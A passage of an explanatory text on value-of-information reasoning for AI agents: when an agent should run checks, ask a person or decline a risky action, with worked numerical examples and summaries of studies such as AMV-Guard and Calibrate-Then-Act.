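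The agent should run its queries before asking a person for approval, and include the results in the request. If it reports that the live database uses the volume it wants to delete, and that the deletion can't be undone, the person has a reason to refuse. If the agent couldn't find out which environments use the volume, it should say so, because the person then has to find out before approving the deletion.

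## Whether a check is worth its cost

Listing the environments that use a volume takes seconds, but testing a restart on a copy of a payment system may take an hour, and asking a person takes up their time. An agent therefore has to compare the time a check takes with what it could gain from the result.

Suppose the maintenance agent counts all losses in minutes of work. Leaving the slow service alone loses 10 minutes. A check takes 1 minute. It gives a warning for 95 percent of the restarts that would fail and comes back clear for 95 percent of those that would succeed. The agent has seen 20 restarts with no failures, so under a uniform prior the chance that the next one fails is 1/22.

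### A check helps only if it can change the decision

It is tempting to score a check by how much safer it makes the restart. But if the agent is going to restart whatever the result, the check doesn't make the restart any safer. Let p be the chance of failure, L the loss from a failure and r the reliability of the check. Before the check, the expected loss from restarting is pL. A failure can follow a clear result, with probability p(1 − r), or a warning, with probability pr. The average loss after the check is therefore

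p(1 − r)L + prL = pL.

In 2,200 incidents like this one, 100 restarts would fail. The check comes back clear in 2,000 incidents, and 5 of those restarts would fail, so a clear result lowers the chance of failure to 0.25 percent. The check gives a warning in the other 200 incidents, and 95 of those restarts would fail, so a warning raises the chance to 47.5 percent. An agent that restarts every time still has all 100 failures and has used 2,200 minutes on checks. The agent benefits from the check only if it leaves the service alone after a warning.

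Wang and colleagues, who gave the example of the sixty-day-old shipping address, prove this for any check that doesn't change the world, as long as the agent updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that scored checks by how much they reduce the expected loss of a fixed action would never find a check worth running.

The value of information is the expected result of the best decision made with it, minus the expected result of the best decision made without it. Ronald Howard applied this definition to a company bidding on a contract in a 1966 paper, reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984). The company's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. With no further information, the best bid is 1.25, and the expected profit is 27/96, or about 0.28.

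Suppose a company bidding for a contract is unsure of both its own cost and the lowest rival bid. Learning its cost exactly would add only 1/96 to its expected profit. Learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, because the company could then bid just below it whenever the contract was worth having. The rival bid is only twice as uncertain as the cost, but learning it is worth 27 times as much. An agent that always checks whatever it is least sure about can therefore waste its effort.

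Howard also pointed out that the value of perfect information is an upper limit on the value of any real check. In the restart example, this limit is never above 9.5 minutes, since the agent can always leave the service alone and lose 10. If a failed restart loses only 2 minutes, the limit is zero. Even an agent that knew the restart would fail should go ahead, because losing 2 minutes is better than losing 10.

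### Restart, check first or leave the service alone

The agent can now compare its options for any loss L, in minutes:

- Restarting at once has an expected loss of L/22.
- Leaving the service alone costs 10.
- Checking first, and restarting only after a clear result, has an expected loss of 1.91 + L/440. The check costs 1 minute, and the one incident in eleven with a warning adds an average of 0.91. One restart in 440 fails despite a clear result.

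The agent should restart the service at once if a failure would mean losing less than about 44 minutes. If the loss would be between 44 and 3,560 minutes, it should check first. Above 3,560 minutes (about two and a half days), it should leave the service alone without checking.

| What a failed restart costs | Restart at once | Check first | Leave alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes (dashboard) | 0.1 | 1.9 | 10 | Restart |
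| 30 minutes | 1.4 | 2.0 | 10 | Restart |
| 480 minutes (payment system, eight hours) | 21.8 | 3.0 | 10 | Check |
| 5,760 minutes (four-day outage) | 261.8 | 15.0 | 10 | Leave alone |

Every row has the same record of past restarts and the same check, so no score based on the record alone could produce all three decisions. A rule such as "check whenever the chance of failure is above 1 percent" would make the agent needlessly check both the dashboard and the service in the last row.

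The check is most valuable when a failure would lose 220 minutes. Without a check, restarting the service and leaving it alone would then both have an expected loss of 10 minutes, so the agent would have no reason to prefer either. Checking first reduces the expected loss to 2.4 minutes.

If the loss were 30 minutes, a warning would change the agent's decision, but this would happen too rarely to justify the check. Below about 21 minutes, the agent should restart even after a warning, so the check would have no benefit.

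### Why an imperfect check has an upper limit

The upper limit exists because a 0.25 percent chance of failure remains even after a clear result. If a failure would lose more than 4,000 minutes, the expected loss from that remaining chance is more than 10 minutes, so the agent should leave the service alone whatever the result. Between 3,560 and 4,000 minutes, a clear result would justify a restart, but the average gain from checking is less than the minute the check takes.

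A more accurate check moves both limits. If it is right 99 percent of the time, the agent should use it for losses between about 34 and 18,600 minutes. With a perfect check there is no upper limit, as long as the check takes less than 9.5 minutes. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent must be able to decline an action directly, not only after it has run out of checks.

A designer can best help an agent facing a possible four-day outage by providing a more reliable check or by making it less harmful to leave the service alone, for example by moving some traffic elsewhere.

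### When the failure chance is wrong

All these limits depend on the estimated chance of failure. The table shows how they move if everything else stays the same:

| Chance of failure | Check first if a failure costs between |
|---|---|
| 1% (the operators' log) | 167 and 16,820 minutes |
| 2.4% (20 clean restarts, Jeffreys prior) | 76 and 6,960 minutes |
| 4.5% (20 clean restarts, uniform prior) | 44 and 3,560 minutes |
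| 10.8% (the true rate behind the operators' log) | 24 and 1,394 minutes |

The operators' log showed a failure rate of 1 percent because the operators had avoided restarting services with damaged disks. If an agent trusts that figure and a failure would lose 100 minutes, it restarts without checking. Its true expected loss is then 10.8 minutes, which checking first would have reduced to 3.0. If a failure would lose 5,760 minutes, the agent checks first and restarts if the check finds no problem. At the true failure rate, restarting after a clear check still has an expected loss of 36 minutes, so the agent should have left the service alone. An agent that took 20 clean restarts to mean a zero chance of failure would never check, however much time a failure would lose.

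Wang and colleagues measured how much such errors matter in a simulation where an agent acts on remembered facts. When their method used the stated confidence in each memory without adjustment, it rarely ran a check, and harmful actions went ahead in 65.8 percent of cases. After they calibrated the confidence against recorded outcomes using all their training data, no harmful actions went ahead. With a tenth of the data, harmful actions went ahead in 3.4 percent of cases, and the method also blocked 14 percent of the safe actions.

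*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studies a simpler choice, in which a language model can answer a question immediately or look up a document first. Looking something up multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a discount. If the discount is 0.8 and the model is right 90 percent of the time after a lookup, looking up earns 0.72 of the full reward on average, so the model should answer directly only if its chance of being right without a lookup is above 72 percent. A model that overestimates that chance will skip lookups it needs.

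On a set of questions about little-known facts, the model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.618. A simple correction fitted to its past answers reduced this to 0.029. Ding and colleagues report that agents given such corrected estimates balanced cost and accuracy better than agents that had to learn the balance from rewards alone. Correcting the probabilities may therefore help more than training the agent to use them.

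### Checks that are useful only together

An agent that values each check separately can miss a useful pair. For the service whose failure would cause a four-day outage, one check with 95 percent reliability is worth nothing, because the agent would leave the service alone even after a clear result. If a second check is just as reliable and its errors are independent of the first's, two clear results lower the chance of failure to about 1 in 7,600. The expected loss from restarting is then less than a minute, so the agent can restart. If the agent runs the second check only when the first is clear, the whole plan has an expected loss of 3.9 minutes, compared with 10 for leaving the service alone.

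The value of checking one fact can also depend on which other facts are known. In Howard's bidding example, learning both the cost and the rival's bid is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger case from planning door-to-door rides with two vehicles. It calculates how far even the safest plan could fall short of the best one if the planner doesn't know a particular fact. For a rule that no passenger may ride longer than 25 minutes, this shortfall is zero if the planner knows none of the other missing facts, but 14.1 percent if it knows all of them.

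The opposite happened with one vehicle's required return time. Not knowing it could cause a 35.3 percent loss at first, but only a 0.7 percent loss once the planner knew everything else. The agent should therefore recalculate the value of the remaining checks after each result.

Wang and colleagues' method looks for the single check with the highest value after subtracting its cost. If no single check is worth running, it looks for a check that would be worth running if a second one followed. On their development data, adding this fallback raised the share of safe actions that went ahead from 17 to 100 percent, with no harmful actions in either case. The average cost of checking rose from 0.06 to 1.21, on a scale where a standard check costs 1.

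Looking two steps ahead takes more computation. With ten checks that each have two possible results, the agent evaluates about 20 outcomes to find the best single check and up to about 400 to find the best pair. It can still miss a group of three checks that are useful only together.

### Testing the rule on remembered facts

Wang and colleagues use the term "action-conditioned memory verification" for the general problem of deciding which remembered facts to recheck before a proposed action, and whether to go ahead or decline. Their method, AMV-Guard, runs after the agent plans an action and before the agent executes it. It lists the facts that the action depends on, estimates the chance that each is wrong, and runs checks according to the rule above. It also blocks any action that still has more than a 5 percent chance of serious loss, even if the average loss looks acceptable.

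The researchers tested it on ToolSandbox, a simulated set of tools for tasks such as sending messages and changing settings. The agent first stored facts it had observed. The researchers then changed parts of the simulated world without telling it, and the agent proposed an action from memory. The changed fact mattered in only some cases, and some checks were unreliable or unavailable. The researchers ran each of the 640 test cases with three random seeds for the results of the checks.

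In 40 of the cases, the agent had proposed the wrong action or misread the request before memory came into it. The measures treat these cases differently:

- Harm at the gate is the share of the other 600 cases in which the gate let the agent's original action through and it was harmful.
- Checking cost is the average total cost of the checks in a case.
- Coverage is the share of the 600 cases in which an action approved by the gate went ahead, including a revised action.
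- Raw harm is the share of all 640 cases in which any action caused a loss above a set limit, including losses from bad plans and misread requests.

| Method | Harm at the gate | Checking cost | Coverage | Raw harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 66.67% | 0 | 100% | 68.75% |
| Every usable check within the budget | 23.67% | 1.976 | 62.67% | 28.02% |
| Static rule | 0% | 1.843 | 38.83% | 6.82% |
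| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.219 | 44.17% | 7.03% |

Harm was so common without checks because two thirds of the proposed actions in this test were harmful. AMV-Guard was therefore less cautious than its coverage of 44.17 percent suggests. It approved every safe original action, a third of the cases, and the rest of its coverage came from revised actions. It declined in 24 percent of cases, and in the remaining 32 percent the agent finished without taking an approved action.

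Running every check still left a lot of harm, because that method acts without weighing the remaining risk. The static rule uses the same information as AMV-Guard but doesn't update its choice of checks after each result. Updating that choice reduced the checking cost by 34 percent and raised the share of tasks completed from 72.3 to 73.9 percent.

With two other language models, the savings were 42 and 59 percent, again with no harm at the gate. But the final results worsened for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model with the largest saving. Its task completion fell from 74.8 to 70.2 percent, and raw harm rose from 14.3 to 15.8 percent.

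In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the action and the evidence the same and changed only the size of the loss. AMV-Guard ran checks in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8 percent of the medium-loss cases and 62.8 percent of the high-loss cases. It let no harmful action through in the high-loss cases, but in the medium-loss cases harmful actions went ahead 64.2 percent of the time. How much harm the method accepts therefore depends on the losses the designer enters.

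The zero in the table is also less general than it looks. About 400 cases had a harmful original action. Even if these were all independent, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of letting one through would be about 0.7 percent, and the true bound is higher because many cases are variations on the same scenario. The study is a preprint, and the researchers designed the changes themselves. They also gave the gate an assumed reliability for each check. The designer of a real system would have to estimate that reliability, and an error in it would move the limits just as an error in the failure chance does.

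The gate can also miss a fact that the action depends on. In a separate test on unfamiliar kinds of tasks, it identified 92 percent of the critical facts, and the harm rate at the gate was 15.2 percent.

The results were weaker on AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps. The researchers transferred only AMV-Guard's decision rule, with a single combined check for each action, and tested it on 100 tasks, with both accurate and outdated memories. Harm at the gate was 7.9 percent with AMV-Guard, 8.4 percent with the static rule and 19.0 percent with no checks. The cost of checking was 21 percent lower with AMV-Guard than with the static rule, but the agent completed 28.0 percent of tasks with AMV-Guard, 30.5 percent with the static rule and 35.5 percent with no checks. The margins of error are wide enough that the small differences between AMV-Guard and the static rule could be due to chance.

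### Deciding whether to ask a person

Asking a person a question is a check that takes up that person's time. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model estimate what a user might want, consider the possible answers to several questions, and calculate how much each question would improve its final choice. The model asks the best question if the expected improvement is worth the user's time, and otherwise acts. In tests with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

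One alternative was to keep asking questions until the model's confidence passed a fixed threshold, but a fixed threshold doesn't account for the stakes. In one test, a correct guess at an animal was worth 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10, so the same remaining doubt justified more questions about the diagnosis. The method that accounts for the stakes depends on the model's own probabilities, so it will undervalue questions if the model is overconfident.

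An agent can sometimes act instead of asking, because the user may correct it afterward. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also counts the value of that correction. If an assistant picks the wrong chart for a report, the user can say so and the assistant can try again. But a correction has no value after a deletion that nobody can undo.

Language-model agents that don't calculate the value of a question are poor at choosing which questions to ask. Tang and colleagues gave four models 43 planning tasks in which a simulated operator, modeled on 79 sessions with real people, knew facts missing from the records. Some of these facts changed which plan was best, and others sounded similar but made no difference. Before submitting a first plan, three of the models learned 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of those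 that didn't. The fourth model asked almost no questions.

Asking more questions didn't solve this. On one group of large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11 questions but learned only 37 percent of the facts that mattered. Across all tasks, its first plan was unworkable 58 percent of the time, the lowest rate of the four models. When the models received all the facts at the start, their plans were unworkable in 5 to 28 percent of tasks, so most of the failures came from missing information rather than poor planning.
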